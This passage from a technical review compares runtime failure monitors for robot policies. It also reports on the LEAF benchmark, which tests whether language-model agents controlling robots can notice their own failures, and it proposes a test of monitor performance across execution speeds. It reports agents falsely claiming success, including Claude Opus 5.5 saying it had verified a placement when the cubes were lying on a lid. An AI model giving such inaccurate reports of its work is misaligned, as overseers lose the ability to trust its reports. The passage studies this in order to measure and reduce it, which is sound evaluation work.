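ReAP's main advantage is timing. It had the best time-weighted accuracy in all four simulated settings, but FIPER beat it on balanced accuracy in three of them. For the comparison, Liu's group trained SAFE's classifiers with a risk that rises steadily during a failed attempt, as ReAP does, instead of SAFE's original labels. On OpenVLA, this raised the time-weighted accuracy of SAFE's MLP from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered its balanced accuracy from 80% to 69%, below ReAP's 77%.

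To check the timing of the alarms, Liu's group had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. On OpenVLA's 75 failed attempts, SAFE's LSTM seemed to warn earliest, on average 10% of the attempt's length before the failure began, but it caught only about 12 failures. FIPER caught 51, but its alarms came on average 49% of the attempt's length after the failure began. ReAP caught 61, and its alarms came 8% early.

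On real robots, with 40 test attempts per task, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. STAC's was 61%, 72% and 55%. With 10 to 20 failures in each test set, small differences between monitors mean little, but the 25-point gap on cubes is large.

### Noticing a failure and succeeding on a retry

A language-model agent that controls a robot can look at the scene and report whether the task is done. That report is also a self-assessment, and a high success rate within several tries doesn't show that the report is accurate. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, a robot that can't tell whether it has succeeded will still succeed within three tries 87.5% of the time, as long as someone else tells it when to try again.

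*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate these abilities. Each of its 40 simulated tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach, such as a lock that opens anticlockwise or a transparent lid over a box. During an attempt, the agent isn't told whether it is succeeding and must find and repair its own errors. After a failed attempt, it is told that it failed and may try again, up to three times in all. Therefore, only repairs within the first attempt test whether the agent can notice a failure unaided.

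The researchers ran six agents on three versions of each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 50% of the time on the first attempt and 87% of the time within three attempts. In 52 of its 60 first-attempt successes, it made an error and repaired it. Claude Opus 5.5 had success rates of 48% on the first attempt and 83% within three, and 39 of its 57 first-attempt successes included a repair. These agents can evidently notice and fix many of their own mistakes.

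To measure how much agents learned from a failure, Xie's group compared ordinary retries with retries by a fresh agent that had no memory of the first attempt. On the tasks where the scene resets, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 45% to 62% with fresh agents and to 86% when it kept its memory. About 17 points of the improvement came from trying again, and another 24 from remembering what had happened.

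The agents' reports of success were much less reliable when a failure was hard to see. On two such tasks, they reported success in 85% of failed attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered a cube towards a box with a transparent lid, and the arm stopped early. The agent concluded that the cube had reached the bottom, released it, and later reported that it had verified the placement, although the cubes were lying on the lid.

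In 69% of these false reports by the two leading agents, the agent noted something unusual in its reasoning log but treated it as normal. The agent inspected the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false reports. In such failures, asking Claude Opus 5.5 to check every goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling it the hidden cause raised it to 88%. Looking again doesn't help much if the image is ambiguous, so the agent has to test its explanation, for example by touching the surface where it thinks there is an opening.

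An agent can succeed more often after retries and still become worse at judging whether it succeeded. RPent, a set of instructions and memory tools for agents, raised GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts from 75% to 84%, but its rate of false success reports also rose, from 22% to 28%. Xie and colleagues wrote their own instructions, which tell the agent to test its assumptions with small reversible movements, recheck completed steps and change its strategy after a failure. These raised success within three attempts to 90% and cut false reports to 14%. Even at 14%, a packing station would need an independent check that the goods are in the box.

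### A test across speeds

None of the monitor studies described here varied the robot's execution speed while scoring the monitor. The nearest result is ParcelStow's calibration error of 0.31, which was for a grasp measure, not a runtime monitor. It is therefore unknown how much worse a monitor tuned at one speed performs at another, but a direct test would not be difficult.

π0 on LIBERO-10 is a suitable policy because it is widely used in monitor studies and succeeds in 80% to 84% of attempts at the original speed, which leaves enough failures to measure. The tester would run it at speed factors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 by splitting or combining its commanded steps, with 800 attempts at each speed. Of these, 300 would go to training the monitors, 100 to setting the thresholds and 400 to scoring the results. Every speed should use the same starting positions, but no position should appear in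 more than one of the three sets.

With 400 scored attempts and 80% success, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. If success falls to 50% at double speed, the test would detect a 0.1 drop in AUROC about three times in four.

The test should compare a classifier trained only at the original speed, the same classifier trained at all four speeds, a monitor that needs no failures (such as FIPER), and a timer adjusted for speed. People who don't know the monitors' scores should mark when each failure begins. The tester should fix the limits for failure before seeing any results, for example:

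| Question | Measure, separately at each speed | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the monitor rank attempts? | AUROC | No better than the timer, or at least 0.1 below its value at the original speed |
| Does the old threshold still work? | False alarms, with the threshold set at the original speed for a 10% limit | More than 20% of successes flagged |
| Do warnings come in time? | Alarm time, start of the failure and stopping time | Fewer than half of all failures flagged early enough to stop |
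| Are the probabilities accurate? | ECE and Brier score | Brier score no lower than p × (1 − p) at that speed |
| Does asking for help pay off? | Success after handing over 20% of attempts | No higher than with random hand-overs |

Measuring AUROC separately at each speed is essential. If the best ACT policy's ParcelStow attempts at the original and double speeds were pooled, a monitor that reported only the speed would have an AUROC of 0.83.

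The threshold test should then be repeated with a threshold set at each new speed. If that brings false alarms back to about 10%, the installer only has to recalibrate. If the ranking fails too, the monitor needs training data from the new speed. If even the classifier trained at all four speeds does no better than the timer at double speed, the robot shouldn't rely on it at that speed, however well it works at the original one.

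Simulation leaves out motor limits, worn joints and camera delay, so the last step is a smaller test on a real arm. With 100 attempts at each of two speeds and 60% success, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.8 is about ±0.09 at each speed. A test of this size is enough to detect a monitor that has stopped working, but not to choose between two good ones.
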